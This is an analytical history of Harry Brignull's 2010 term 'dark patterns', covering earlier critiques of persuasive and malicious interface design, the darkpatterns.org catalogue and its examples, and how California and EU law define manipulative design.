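# Harry Brignull's 2010 coinage of "dark patterns" and the founding of darkpatterns.org

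## Criticism of manipulative design before the term existed

Harry Brignull is a British user-experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science. In July 2010 he proposed the term "dark patterns" for user interfaces that companies carefully craft to trick people into doing things, and he then launched a website, darkpatterns.org, to catalogue them. Both the tricks and criticism of them predate 2010. Researchers at Stanford had been writing about the ethics of persuasive software since the late 1990s, and in April 2010 two researchers at the US Military Academy published a classification of hostile interfaces, with survey data, using a different term.

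### The trade's vocabulary

A user interface is what a person uses to operate a product, such as the screen, keypad and prompts on a cash machine or the text, buttons, boxes and menus on a website. User experience (UX) designers plan how people will use and perceive a product, and they must reconcile users' needs with the goals of the business. In *A primer on design industry terminology*, a chapter of his 2023 book *Deceptive Patterns*, Brignull gives online payment as an example. People want a checkout to be quick and painless, so the designer simplifies it, whereas someone who switches on a games console wants to savour the experience.

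A design pattern is a common solution to a recurring problem. One example is the sign-in box, which has a username field, a password field below it, a button, and a link for people who have forgotten their password. Designers borrowed the idea of patterns from architecture. An antipattern is just as common, but it is a bad solution that comes from error or carelessness. An example is an order form that erases everything the customer has typed because one field was wrong. This annoys the customer and may lose the company the sale, though nobody intended either result.

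In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a page to different users and compares what they do. The versions may differ only in the colour of a button. Douglas Bowman, once a leading visual designer at Google, complained in 2009 that a team there could not decide between two blues and so was testing 41 shades. The method measures what people click but does not show whether they understood what they were clicking. In *When persuasion becomes deception*, Brignull imagines a company that wants fewer customers to cancel their accounts. It hides the cancellation feature from half of them, and that version wins the test because fewer of those customers cancel.

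### Persuasive technology and its ethics

In 1997 a group at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, met to discuss computers designed to influence people. They called the subject "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies". The Stanford researcher BJ Fogg, its leading figure, defined a persuasive computer in *Persuasive Computers* (1998) as an interactive technology that changes a person's attitudes or behaviours. He also required intent, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Machines have no intentions either, so on Fogg's account a computer is persuasive only if the people who make, distribute or adopt it intend to change someone's attitudes or behaviour.

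Most of Fogg's examples were wholesome, such as a CD-ROM that praised children for eating vegetables, but a few troubled him. One was a software installer that seems to require the user to register with the company, then dials the company by itself to pass on personal information. It would have fit well in Brignull's catalogue. Fogg's test was to ask who gains and who loses, and in this case the company gains at the user's expense. He wanted designers, at a minimum, to avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom. He thought researchers should act as watchdogs by identifying persuasive techniques, studying their effects, publishing what they find and, where a product does harm, taking action or pressing others to.

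Fogg later drew the boundary more tightly. In his 2003 book *Persuasive Technology*, he still defined the technology broadly, as any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviours. But in the first chapter he defined persuasion as an attempt to change people "without using coercion or deception". When he asked students for examples of persuasion on the web, some brought in banner ads with fake warnings that the computer was running low on resources. Fogg ruled these out because they worked by deception, which he considered a separate topic from captology. This was a reasonable limit for the field, but it excluded trick interfaces from the research programme that was arguably best placed to study them. The programme also had influence in industry. MIT Technology Review (2010) reported that Fogg had taught many people who went on to work at Facebook and Google.

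The most developed early ethics came from Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander, whose "Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology" appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in May 1999. They judged an act of persuasion by its motivations, its methods and its outcomes, and they put responsibility for a persuasive machine on the people who build and buy it. They offered eight principles, here in paraphrase:

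1. The intended outcome must never be one that people would call unethical if it came about without the technology, or without any persuasion.
2. The designers' motives must never be ones that people would call unethical behind ordinary persuasion.
3. Designers must take responsibility for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted.
4. They must respect users' privacy at least as much as their own.
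5. Any technology that passes personal information to a third party needs close scrutiny on privacy grounds.
6. Designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
7. The technology must not misinform people in order to persuade them.
8. Designers should never try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

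An airline's payment page might have the box beside "Add travel insurance" already ticked. Nothing on the page is false, so the seventh principle, on misinformation, may not cover this, but the sixth, on disclosure, does. To comply, the airline would have to explain beside the box that it ticked it in advance and expects to sell more policies because some customers won't notice. That explanation would prevent most of those sales. The airline might invoke the principle's exception by arguing that insurance protects forgetful travellers, so disclosure would defeat a good purpose. This is a weakness in the principle, since almost any seller can describe a sale as a kindness. But the exception covers only goals that are already ethical, and charging people for a policy they never chose is hard to describe that way.

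Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander thought of the principles as risk factors, so the more of them a design broke, the more likely it was to be ethically problematic. Each year they also asked students to invent "dark side" designs, persuasive technologies with troubling implications. The phrase resembles Brignull's later "dark patterns", but the metaphor is far too common to prove a connection.

### Malicious interfaces

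Fogg had set deception aside, but people in computer security took it up. Gregory Conti and Edward Sobiesk, who both taught at the US Military Academy at West Point, wrote *Malicious Interface Design* for the World Wide Web conference in Raleigh in the last week of April 2010. They set out to classify deliberately hostile interfaces and to gauge their effect on users. They defined a malicious interface as one whose designer deliberately sacrifices the user's experience to put the designer's own goals ahead of the user's. They noted that earlier books had illustrated bad design to help novices, and insisted that "poor design is not malicious design". Brignull made nearly the same distinction between antipatterns and dark patterns ten weeks later.

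The classification came from a 12-month study of websites, desktop software and everyday machines such as petrol pumps. To check it for gaps, Conti and Sobiesk asked 22 undergraduates to find as many techniques as they could, and asked roughly 75 people at the Hackers on Planet Earth (HOPE) conference what was missing. The final version had 11 categories.

| Category | An instance Conti and Sobiesk give |
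|---|---|
| Coercion | A form demands contact details before the user can go on |
| Confusion | A question contains a double or triple negative |
| Distraction | An advertisement blinks or moves |
| Exploiting errors | A mistyped web address leads to an advertisement |
| Forced work | The user has to sit through an advertisement for some seconds |
| Interruption | An advertisement covers the article the user is reading |
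| Manipulating navigation | The free version of a program is far harder to find than the paid one |
| Obfuscation | The close button on a video advertisement has very low contrast |
| Restricting functionality | Mailing-list boxes come already ticked, with no "unselect all" |
| Shock | Vandals post seizure-inducing graphics on an epilepsy forum |
| Trick | An advertisement looks like a news story |

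The pre-ticked insurance box would belong in the same category as the mailing-list boxes. Other entries are very different from what Brignull had in mind. A blinking advertisement annoys people but doesn't deceive them, and the people who attacked the epilepsy forum were not selling anything.

Conti and Sobiesk asked 27 HOPE attendees to rate how much eight of these techniques frustrated them, from 1 (no frustration) to 7 (extreme frustration). Coerced registration or payment had the lowest average, 5.15, followed by blinking or animated advertisements at 5.37. Unnecessary interruptions averaged 6.22. Software that installs itself without permission averaged 6.96, so nearly everyone gave it the maximum. Conti and Sobiesk suspected that the two lowest-rated techniques scored lower because people could easily get round them, by registering or by running an ad blocker.

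These numbers are weak evidence. Twenty-seven people at a hacker conference are a small and unusual sample, and Conti and Sobiesk themselves pointed out that such advanced users notice malicious techniques far more than the average person does. The survey also included no comparison with interfaces that were merely bad, so it can't show that malicious design annoys people more than incompetent design. And a frustration scale misses the most effective tricks, because people who never notice the insurance on their bill don't get frustrated by it.

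In further surveys, Conti and Sobiesk asked how much frustration people would tolerate from nine kinds of website and how much they expected to meet there. They believed that designers aim just below the point at which users give up and leave, so they predicted that tolerance would exceed expectation for most sites. Instead, among 61 undergraduates, expectation exceeded tolerance for eight of the nine kinds, and the security experts showed the same pattern. The expert comparison is weak because the 27 people who reported their expectations were at HOPE, while the 47 who reported their tolerance were at Black Hat and Defcon. The undergraduates answered both questions, though, and if they kept using sites that exceeded their stated limits, those limits are a poor guide to behaviour. Conti and Sobiesk drew a similar lesson and called for studies of what users actually do.

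### The EFF asks for a word

On 26 April 2010, the day the Raleigh conference opened, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, was trying to make sense of Facebook's latest privacy settings. It asked its Twitter and Facebook followers for a simple term for creating "deliberately confusing jargon and user-interfaces" that trick people into sharing more about themselves than they want to.

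Tim Jones reported the answers for the EFF three days later, in an article titled "Facebook's 'Evil Interfaces'". The suggestions included "bait-and-phish" and "confuser-interface-design". By far the most popular ones played on the name of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, even though the question had not mentioned the company. One Twitter user proposed the verb "zuck", the source of "zuckering", giving the example of an interface that had "zuckered" its victim into sharing 50 wedding photos. Jones turned "zuckering" down because the EFF wanted something less personal and more self-explanatory. He preferred "evil interfaces", which another user had taken from a talk by Conti. Conti had given that talk, *Evil Interfaces* (2008), at the HOPE conference on 18 July 2008, almost two years before Brignull proposed his term.

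Jones's main example was a checkbox that controlled who could see a user's list of friends. Facebook had added it after protests but put it on the profile page, where few people would look, instead of with the privacy settings. He also described a new feature that gave partner websites access to users' "publicly available" Facebook information. The sharing was opt-out, and refusing it took far more work than accepting it.

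Jones conceded that "evil" was perhaps a little strong, since bad interfaces can come from good intentions. Any definition that rests on intent has this difficulty, because outsiders can see a design but not the reasons it was approved. Fogg had already warned in 1998 that inferring intentions is "tricky business". Jones argued that one accident that helps a company at its users' expense looks suspicious, and that coincidence stops being a good explanation when the same company keeps having similar accidents over the same issue. That seems right as a rule of thumb, although it works better for judging a company than for judging any single checkbox.

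### Where the practices came from

None of these critics wrote a history of the tricks themselves. Arvind Narayanan, Arunesh Mathur, Marshini Chetty and Mihir Kshirsagar published one in 2020, "Dark Patterns: Past, Present, and Future". The three trends they name do not include persuasive technology.

"Dark Patterns: Past, Present, and Future" (2020), by Arvind Narayanan and his co-authors, traces dark patterns to three earlier trends. The first is deceptive retail, such as shops advertising closing-down sales when they are not closing. The second is nudging. From the 1970s psychologists showed that people make predictable errors, and the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Nudge* (2008) that governments and employers should arrange choices to steer people towards their own good. Defaults are the classic tool, because most people don't change them. Businesses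 adopted the same methods for their own benefit. Narayanan and his co-authors consider the third trend, growth hacking, the most direct ancestor of dark patterns. Growth hacking combines design, programming and marketing to win users fast. Hotmail did it in 1996 by adding an advertisement for itself to every email its users sent. Later companies obtained people's address books, often by deception, and sent invitations to everyone in them. Once growth ran out, the same specialists turned to getting more money from existing users. They used A/B testing to tune each trick, down to the number of minutes on a fake countdown clock.

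This account persuasively explains how the tricks became so effective and widespread, but it explains their origins less well. Fogg's deceptive installer dates from 1998, ten years before *Nudge*. Conti and Sobiesk cite a 1995 paper in which Ian Parberry had already sorted shareware into "nagware", which keeps reminding the user to register, and "crippleware", which disables key functions. Only the retail strand is clearly old enough to explain these earlier examples.

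### What Brignull drew on

In *Diving into the world of deception*, the opening part of his 2023 book, Brignull traces the idea of dark patterns partly to his interest in design patterns. He also knew about antipatterns, and he recalls doodling in the margins in 2010 when he realised there was another type that nobody was talking about, one that benefited the business and harmed the user. He wrote this account 13 years later, so it deserves some caution, but it is supported by *Dark Patterns*, the July 2010 blog post that introduced the term and contrasted it with antipatterns (Brignull, 2010).

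Brignull also thanks Cennydd Bowles, in the acknowledgements to *Deceptive Patterns*, for help with the first talk he wrote on the subject. The catalogue's *Privacy Zuckering* entry (2010) borrows the EFF's definition and credits Jones's article.

There is no such evidence for Fogg. Brignull mentions neither Fogg nor persuasive technology as a field in the July 2010 post, in the opening part of the book or in *When persuasion becomes deception*. The omission is most striking in the last of these, where he asks whether pre-ticked boxes are really "persuasion" when the customer doesn't know what is going on, which is very close to the distinction Fogg drew in 2003. In *Dark Patterns: Deception vs. Honesty in UI Design*, a 2011 article for the web magazine *A List Apart*, the authorities he quotes are the usability writers Steve Krug and Jakob Nielsen and the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Miquel-Ribé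 (2019) made this connection in *Dark User Experience*, which presents the ethics of persuasive technology as theoretical work that preceded Brignull's term. A UX designer in 2010 could easily have come across Fogg. *Design for Persuasion, 1st October, Brussels* (Lockton, 2009) advertised an event at which Fogg and the design researcher Dan Lockton would both speak, but this shows only that similar work was going on nearby.

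Brignull's site now recommends Conti and Sobiesk's paper as a taxonomy of dark patterns, "though they do not use the term", but this doesn't show that he knew the paper in 2010. He wrote in 2023 that at the time he was "probably the only researcher looking closely" at manipulative interfaces. As a description of the field this is wrong, because Conti had been lecturing on them since 2008. It is also a little surprising, because the Jones article that darkpatterns.org credited describes Conti's talk and gives his examples. Brignull was more accurate in *A List Apart* in 2011, when he wrote that web designers never talked about deceptive interfaces and had no terminology for them. The existing terms came from security researchers and digital-rights campaigners, and a working designer could learn little from "evil" or "malicious" except that somebody disapproved, whereas designers already used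 the word "pattern" every day.

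## The 2010 coinage and what the definition covers

Brignull came up with the term while preparing a talk for the September 2010 UX Brighton conference. In his blog post of 8 July, he proposed the name, told readers about the talk, and asked them for good examples, which he promised to credit in his slides. He did not mention a website.

A widely repeated account says instead that Brignull coined the term on 28 July 2010 by registering the domain darkpatterns.org, but he had already been using it in public for 20 days. The date on the post comes from the copy on his own site, but the conference organisers' messages support it. Danny Hope (2010) started the mailing-list thread *Announcing UX Brighton 2010* on 1 July to sell tickets. On 27 July, the day before the supposed registration, his fellow organiser James Page added a list of speakers that gave Brignull's subject as "Dark Patterns".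 The term was therefore in use before 28 July even if the post is disregarded.

In A List Apart, Brignull dated the site's creation to August 2010, but he may well have registered the domain on 28 July, since people often register a domain before they have anything to put on it.

He gave five examples in the post:

- Low-cost airlines put insurance in the customer's basket without asking.
- Social networks, Facebook above all, deliberately make it hard for people to cut down their list of contacts or make their content private.
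- Email senders make people log in, with a password they forgot long ago, before they can unsubscribe. Brignull noted that the 2008 rules under CAN-SPAM, the American law on commercial email, forbade this and that many senders ignored them.
- Services ask for a user's email or Twitter password in order to find friends, then send those friends messages that seem to come from the user.
- Supermarkets stop shoppers comparing prices by selling goods in bundles of different sizes.

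The supermarket is an odd example because a shelf of multipacks is not a user interface in the usual sense. But in the post, Brignull was still writing about "design patterns" in general.

### The talk and the code of ethics

UX Brighton's *Schedule* lists Brignull's talk on 13 September 2010, from 11:00 to 11:30. Hope had advertised a day on "designing for behaviour", at which designers would learn how customers think from behavioural economics, cognitive psychology and linguistics. Brignull showed the audience, who had paid to learn how to apply psychology, how companies were already misusing it. The closing speaker was Rory Sutherland, vice-chairman of the advertising agency Ogilvy Group UK.

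He shared his slides on his blog, 90 Percent of Everything, and his website still lists the video under the title "Dark Patterns: User Interfaces Designed to Trick People". The fullest early press description is Engadget's *'Dark Patterns' gives name and definition to scammy web design practices* (2010), from 21 September. Its writer had expected to learn about new techniques but recognised nearly all of them. Retailers slipped items into shopping carts, services were easy to join and nearly impossible to leave, and checkboxes left people unsure whether they were signing up for spam or refusing it. The writer was struck that big, respected brands did these things as readily as scammers did, which suggested there was hardly any stigma attached.

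To counter dark patterns, Brignull proposed a code of ethics for interface designers. Engadget's writer imagined designers confronting pushy bosses with it, and customers confronting brands. Michael Angeles, who wrote about the talk on the design site Konigi, reported that Brignull also wanted professional associations to acknowledge that the practices were unethical. Angeles thought this was as simple a principle as a profession could adopt, and compared it to medicine's "First, do no harm."

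Engadget promised to publish the code once there was one, but the call seems to have produced little. In his A List Apart article the following year, Brignull did not repeat it and put his hopes in bad publicity instead. The User Experience Professionals Association had a code of professional conduct by 2013, but it is unclear whether the talk influenced it. A code would also have been harder to enforce in design than in medicine. A doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to practise, whereas Brignull concedes in Deceptive Patterns that the design industry has very few universally recognised certifications. A designer who cited the code to refuse a boss's request would have had no institution to back them, and the boss could have given the job to someone else.

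### The conditions in the definition

In the July post Brignull described a dark pattern as "crafted with great attention to detail, and a solid understanding of human psychology", in order to trick users into doing things they would not otherwise have done. The early text of darkpatterns.org, which Angeles quoted, added that such designs "do not have the user's interests in mind". Together these give four conditions:

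1. Somebody crafted the design carefully.
2. They drew on knowledge of psychology.
3. The design works by a trick.
4. As a result, users do something they would not otherwise have done, against their own interests.

Brignull also ruled out outright scams, because he wanted techniques that "above-board products and services" use.

The second condition, an understanding of psychology, is the least important part of the definition. A junior designer who copies a pre-ticked insurance box from a rival airline may know nothing about psychology, and the box will sell just as much insurance. Brignull leaves psychology out when he restates his 2010 definition in Deceptive Patterns. It is probably best to read the condition as a description of the typical case.

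The first condition separates dark patterns from antipatterns, which come from carelessness. The third separates them from honest persuasion. Brignull's 2011 article is more helpful than the post on this distinction because it shows the same psychology used both honestly and deceptively. People tend to stick with defaults, so an honest designer makes the safest option the default, while a deceptive one picks whatever makes money. People copy each other, so an honest shop publishes its customers' reviews unedited, while a deceptive one displays the flattering ones and buries the rest. Both honest and deceptive companies are trying to influence the customer, but the deceptive ones depend on the customer not noticing something.

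The exclusion of scams is harder to justify on Brignull's terms. He called scams "clumsy and easy to identify", but plenty of them are neither. A fake bank login page can be a carefully crafted trick, built on a sound grasp of psychology and ruinous for its victim, so it meets all four conditions. It differs from a dark pattern in who runs it, which has nothing to do with the design. That distinction does make sense for a campaign, since criminals don't care about being named and shamed and an airline might.

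### Free trials that turn into paid plans

In A List Apart, Brignull tested the limits of the definition with the example of free trials that ask for a credit card at the start and later begin charging it. He called this practice "forced continuity" and placed three companies on a scale from honest to deceptive.

Apple's MobileMe, a subscription service for email and online storage, was at the honest end. Its card form had a prominent, clearly worded explanation at the top, and Apple emailed customers seven days before the first charge. A well-known DVD rental company was in the middle. It explained the terms just as clearly but sent no reminder, so some customers forgot and found out from their card bills. A credit-rating service was at the far end. Its card form included a question and answer about why the company wanted the card, and the question and first line of the answer gave the impression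 that it was verifying the customer's identity. Customers had to read the whole answer to learn that the company intended to bill them monthly.

MobileMe involves no trick, and the credit-rating form meets every condition of the definition. The DVD company is harder to classify because its customers understood the deal when they signed up, but some were no longer thinking about it when the company charged them. The definition does not specify whether a trick depends on what customers understand at sign-up or when they are charged.

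Brignull called the question difficult and offered a defence of the company. Posting discs costs money, reminders reduce the number of people who go on to pay, and with thin margins a reminder might make the free trial unaffordable. This explains why the company might not want to send reminders, but it doesn't show that leaving them out is honest. If the company can afford the trial only because enough people forget about it, those people are paying for everyone else's trial. Still, the example supports Brignull's decision to draw a scale, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that a design either meets or fails.

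### Accidents that make money

Brignull defined dark patterns as carefully crafted, but he wrote in the same 2011 article that some businesses implement them "by mistake or misadventure". In Deceptive Patterns he calls some of them "profitable accidents". His example is a subscription offer whose writer carelessly fails to make the recurring charges clear. Revenue jumps and the business comes to rely on it, perhaps without anyone there knowing why it went up.

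Under the July 2010 definition, this page is an antipattern because it comes from a mistake. The only difference from the form that wipes out a customer's typing is that this mistake makes the business money. One could keep the definition by saying that the page becomes a dark pattern once somebody understands its effect and keeps it. That reading fits Brignull's account of why companies keep these designs, which is that no manager wants to be the one whose "improvements" made profits fall overnight. But it doesn't cover a business that never finds out where the money is coming from.

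A/B testing makes the problem worse. Brignull compared three ways of asking customers whether they want marketing messages. The first has plain boxes to tick for yes. The second has two boxes, only one of which is labelled with a double negative, so people who tick both or neither still agree to something. The third makes everyone choose an answer before going on. He expected the second to collect the most agreements and so win a test, and he suggested that careless testing might be making the web "evolve toward dark patterns". This is a plausible prediction, but he reported no test results. If he is right, testing can produce much of the deception that the definition attributes to a designer's craft. Somebody still had to write the double negative, but it might have been one of twenty drafts, and the person who approved the winner might have looked only at the test results.

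By 2013 Brignull was placing much of the blame on how companies set targets. An employee who has to raise a figure and has no honest way to do it may build a dark pattern without thinking of it as one. That explanation is more believable than the idea that the profession is full of schemers, and it further weakens the first condition of the original definition.

### Obstruction that deceives nobody

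The requirement that a dark pattern involve a trick was a problem from the start, because some of the examples in the July post don't obviously include one. Someone who has to find an old password to unsubscribe knows what is happening and is annoyed by it. A shopper comparing a six-pack with an eight-pack can see both prices and both quantities, so the supermarket hasn't lied, though it has made the arithmetic tedious.

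In the email example, the trick could be in the sign-up, because people who subscribe to a newsletter don't expect to need a password to leave. This explanation may also fit Facebook, but it doesn't fit the supermarket example.

Brignull has since accepted the point, writing in Deceptive Patterns that "not all of these patterns are deceptive". His opening example there is a case of obstruction, the shop at London Gatwick Airport that passengers must walk through between security and the departure lounge. The path winds to keep the goods in the middle of their view. He calls this coercion and manipulation, and only "arguably" and slightly deceptive, in that the airport asks people to arrive two hours early without mentioning the shop. The harm to each traveller is small, but more than 40 million people a year pass through Gatwick, so persuading even a few per cent of them to buy something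 is worth a great deal.

### Legal wording that turns on effect

Conti and Sobiesk had defined malicious interfaces by intent, and Brignull's definition, with its phrase "carefully crafted to trick", largely did too. The lawmakers who later adopted his term moved away from using intent as the test.

| Wording | Must somebody intend the result? | Must the design deceive? | What happens to the user |
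|---|---|---|---|
| Brignull's July 2010 post | Yes | Yes | Does things they would not otherwise have done |
| California's privacy law | No, but intent is a factor | No | Loses autonomy, decision-making or choice to a substantial degree |
| Recital 67 of the EU's Digital Services Act | No | No | Becomes materially less able to make autonomous and informed choices |

California's statute covers an interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect" of subverting or impairing the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Under the implementing regulation, in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*, a business's intent is "not determinative" but still something to consider. Michael Macko, deputy director of enforcement at the California Privacy Protection Agency, went a little further in a statement reproduced on Brignull's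 site, Deceptive Patterns: "Dark patterns aren't about intent, they're about effect".

Cozen O'Connor's *California Announces Dark Patterns as an Enforcement Priority* describes a case where the definition matters. To comply with a new law, a company adds a privacy choice to an existing menu, where customers don't notice it or struggle to use it. The result is an antipattern by Brignull's 2010 definition, but in California it can be a dark pattern. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent there, so a company that relied on it to sell personal data would be treated as though it had never asked.

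Dropping the intent requirement makes enforcement much easier, since an investigator no longer needs an email proving the company planned the deception. The rule also covers profitable designs that companies found by accident or through A/B testing, which harm users just as much as deliberate ones. But it no longer distinguishes deception from incompetence. A lot of ordinary bad design impairs people's choices, so the law now relies on the word "substantial" to exclude it, and that word is much vaguer than "trick". Keeping intent as a factor seems a sensible compromise, since it lets the regulator go easier on a company that made an honest mistake.

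In *Recital 67*, the EU text covers practices that distort or impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", which leaves some doubt about whether a deliberate trick that fooled nobody would count. The recital also calls for a ban on "deceiving or nudging" users. Read literally, that would cover a good deal of honest persuasion that Brignull's trick condition excluded, including defaults that help people. A recital only guides the reading of a law, and the prohibition itself is in Article 25. In *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act*, Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues (2026) mapped 59 known dark patterns onto the three kinds of autonomy violation in that article. They also identified eight new design factors that can help determine when a pattern violates autonomy, which suggests how much the legal wording leaves open.

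Both texts count more practices as dark patterns than Brignull's definition does, but they apply more narrowly, California's to privacy and the EU's to online platforms. An airline that sells its own tickets is generally not a platform, so Brignull's first example from July 2010, the insurance in the basket, may fall outside both definitions, although other consumer laws can cover it. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would extend a ban across consumer law. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) describes dark patterns as tricks that push people into decisions they "might not otherwise make", which is very close to Brignull's 2010 wording. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and Council have yet to take positions on the proposal.

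### What makes the pattern dark

In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), Arunesh Mathur and his co-authors compared 19 definitions from research papers, laws and official reports and found no element common to all of them. Eight left out the designer's role, and ten included neither a benefit to the company nor harm to the user. The examples often did not match the definitions. The researchers saw no trick in "confirmshaming", Brignull's name for making people feel guilty about declining an offer, since users can see what the company is doing. They also pointed out that obstruction can be "entirely truthful".

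Their account of Brignull needs correcting. They wrote that he introduced the term on darkpatterns.org, and they quoted a wording about "tricks used in websites and apps" as his 2010 definition, though they cited it to 2018. That wording omits the mentions of careful crafting and psychology that appear in the July 2010 post. As a result, they did not list Brignull among those who require intent or the abuse of a designer's knowledge. They also listed California's statute among the definitions that involve a designer's intent, but the state's regulator does not now read it that way.

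Mathur and his co-authors asked what is wrong with these designs rather than proposing a twentieth definition, and offered four criteria for judging them. A design may harm the individual user, harm people collectively, undermine the aims of a regulation, or undermine the user's autonomy. None of the four requires deception, so they fit Brignull's supermarket example much better. The shopper may pay too much, and if enough shoppers can't compare prices, shops have less reason to compete on them. The criteria also cover cases like that of Instacart, the grocery delivery company, whose app kept beeping at its workers until they accepted lower-paid jobs. The beeping used up the workers' attention without deceiving them.

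Each test has a difficulty, as the paper acknowledges. To show that a design made someone worse off, a researcher has to know what that person would have preferred, and preferences are unstable and hard to measure. Critics add that all marketing shapes what people want. The autonomy test covers nearly everything in the literature, but it also covers interfaces that interfere with a decision and leave the person better off, and it doesn't clearly separate dark patterns from persuasive advertising. The regulatory test is the easiest to measure, but it provides no reason for having the regulation.

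One version of the autonomy test asks whether people chose something they would not have chosen if the company had arranged the options differently. This closely resembles the last part of Brignull's July 2010 sentence, and an experimenter can measure it by showing one group the suspect page and another group a neutral one. However, it is hard to decide what a neutral page looks like. With the marketing boxes, a plain opt-in produces few agreements partly because some people never notice the question, while a compulsory yes or no makes everybody answer. Brignull considered both designs honest, but they could easily produce different agreement rates, and the double-negative version would then look worse compared with one than with the other.

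## The darkpatterns.org catalogue and its early examples

Brignull built his catalogue from examples, so it didn't depend on a settled definition of dark patterns. He set up darkpatterns.org as a wiki, a website that visitors can edit. Each page covered one type of trick, starting with a definition, followed by screenshots from real websites with the company's name, often the month, and an explanation of what customers were likely to miss. The aim was at the top of the main page: "Embarrass organisations into stopping the use of Dark Patterns".

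Brignull later ended open editing, announcing in an undated notice on the main page that the site was "no longer a wiki, due to vandalism". He asked people to email him screenshots and walkthroughs, which he would try to put online. He still called the site a wiki in A List Apart in 2011, and the surviving copies of other pages carry timestamps from 5 October 2012. If the copy of the main page is about as old, it happened between those dates. After the change, companies could no longer reply directly beneath an accusation, as Audible had done, and everything had to go through Brignull, who ran the site as a side project.

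Judging by their timestamps, the surviving pages show the catalogue about two years after its launch, with later updates and at least one renamed type. The dates beside the examples also don't always match the dates of the evidence. The entry on LA Fitness, an American chain of gyms, is labelled "August 2010", but its evidence is a screenshot from June 2007 and a membership form from December 2009. Several other screenshots date from July 2010, before the site existed, so Brignull had probably gathered them for his talk.

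### The early types

In the catalogue's *Sneak into Basket* entry, a customer sets out to buy one thing and the site adds another, often through a box or button on an earlier page. In July 2010, the travel site Travelocity included a question about insurance on the page where customers reviewed their booking, with "yes" already selected. The insurance cost $19.95, which the entry's author thought was clever pricing because it was just below the amount that people would notice and act on. Brignull likewise argued in A List Apart that a shop that adds $100 to a $20 purchase will lose the sale, but that even customers who spot a fee of a few dollars probably won't go through another shop's checkout to avoid it.

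The entry's most complicated example is an undated car-insurance page from the RAC, a British motoring organisation. The page displayed two monthly payment plans prominently and put the total cost by instalments, £1,194.96, and the cash price, £1,101.26, in small type below the button. A customer who noticed a text link to a single payment could save £93.70, about 8.5 per cent of the cash price. The page also ticked the box for legal cover in advance. Strictly, only the legal cover fits the definition, because the £93.70 was a charge for paying monthly, not an extra item. The entry's author recognised this and named a second type, "Price Comparison Prevention", for the payment plans.

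Another example includes evidence of why a company chose a design, which outsiders rarely see. In October 2010, Adobe's download page for Flash Player had a pre-ticked box that also installed a McAfee security scanner. An Adobe employee explained on Twitter that McAfee was a paying customer, and the entry's author concluded that McAfee had insisted on the tick. The employee also discussed how an opt-in box would affect the number of installations, so someone had clearly considered how many people would leave the box ticked.

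"Roach Motel", named after a cockroach trap, meant a situation that is easy to get into and hard to get out of. People could join LA Fitness online but had to cancel by post. The *Roach Motel* entry described this as a broad category that "subsumes most types listed on this site", so the list was never a strict classification. Contributors filed Microsoft's Xbox Live under "Forced Continuity", for example, though it also clearly fit "Roach Motel" because customers could sign up on the web or on the console but had to telephone to leave.

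This looseness did little harm on a site meant to help people recognise tricks, but it would complicate counting them, because the RAC page alone would appear under two headings. Conti and Sobiesk had tested their categories for gaps, whereas Brignull built his list from whatever examples he and his contributors came across.

The *Forced Continuity* entry (2010) describes a free trial that turns into a paid plan without an adequate reminder or a quick and easy way to cancel. The entry is stricter than Brignull's A List Apart article, which left the DVD company's missing reminders an open question. The site first called the type "Silent Credit Card Roll-over" but changed the name because marketers already used "forced continuity".

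Brignull's July post already included "friend spam", which the online coding school Treehouse defines as asking permission to access an address book and then spamming the contacts. The dated example is from December 2010 and involves Goodreads, a website where people catalogue and discuss their books.

The *Privacy Zuckering* entry used the EFF's definition and gave Facebook's new privacy controls of August 2010 as its example. Facebook presented the controls as simple, but a user who wanted full privacy had to visit several pages, and the EFF had made a video explaining how. James Home, an interface designer, drew up a far simpler version, which is good evidence that the complexity was avoidable. The entry's author suggested that Facebook had not built anything similar because it might slow the company's growth, which is plausible but only a guess about motive.

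The trick question with the longest history is Ryanair's. Consumerist's *RyanAir Hides Travel Insurance Opt-Out Under "Country Of Residence" Drop-Down* reported it in September 2010, when the catalogue called the type an "anti-scan trick question". Brignull's current site calls the type "trick wording" and explains Ryanair's version in *Trick wording*. Customers booking a flight came to a menu with the prominent instruction "Please select a country of residence". Selecting a country also bought travel insurance, and most customers would do this and carry on, because people scan web pages instead of reading them. To refuse the insurance, they had to scroll through the menu to "No travel insurance required", listed between Latvia and Lithuania.

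### The Wired sign-up form

Brignull still introduces the subject in Deceptive Patterns with a form from October 2010. The form, for people signing up with Condé Nast's magazine Wired, had four rows of two boxes. A tick meant "yes" in two rows and "no" in the other two.

| Row | Messages | A tick means | Permissions if all boxes are blank | Permissions if all boxes are ticked | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
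| 1 | Wired and Condé Nast, by email or SMS | Yes | 0 | 2 | Leave both blank |
| 2 | Wired and Condé Nast, by post or phone | No | 2 | 0 | Tick both |
| 3 | Partner companies, by email or SMS | Yes | 0 | 2 | Leave both blank |
| 4 | Partner companies, by post or phone | No | 2 | 0 | Tick both |
| Total | | | 4 | 4 | |

Someone who skips the section agrees to post and phone calls from Condé Nast and its partners. Ticking every box stops those but permits emails and text messages from both. Anyone who fills in all four rows the same way grants exactly four permissions. Ticking only the left-hand box in each row, for example, permits email and phone calls. The only way to refuse all contact is to leave rows 1 and 3 blank and tick both boxes in rows 2 and 4, which requires reading every row.

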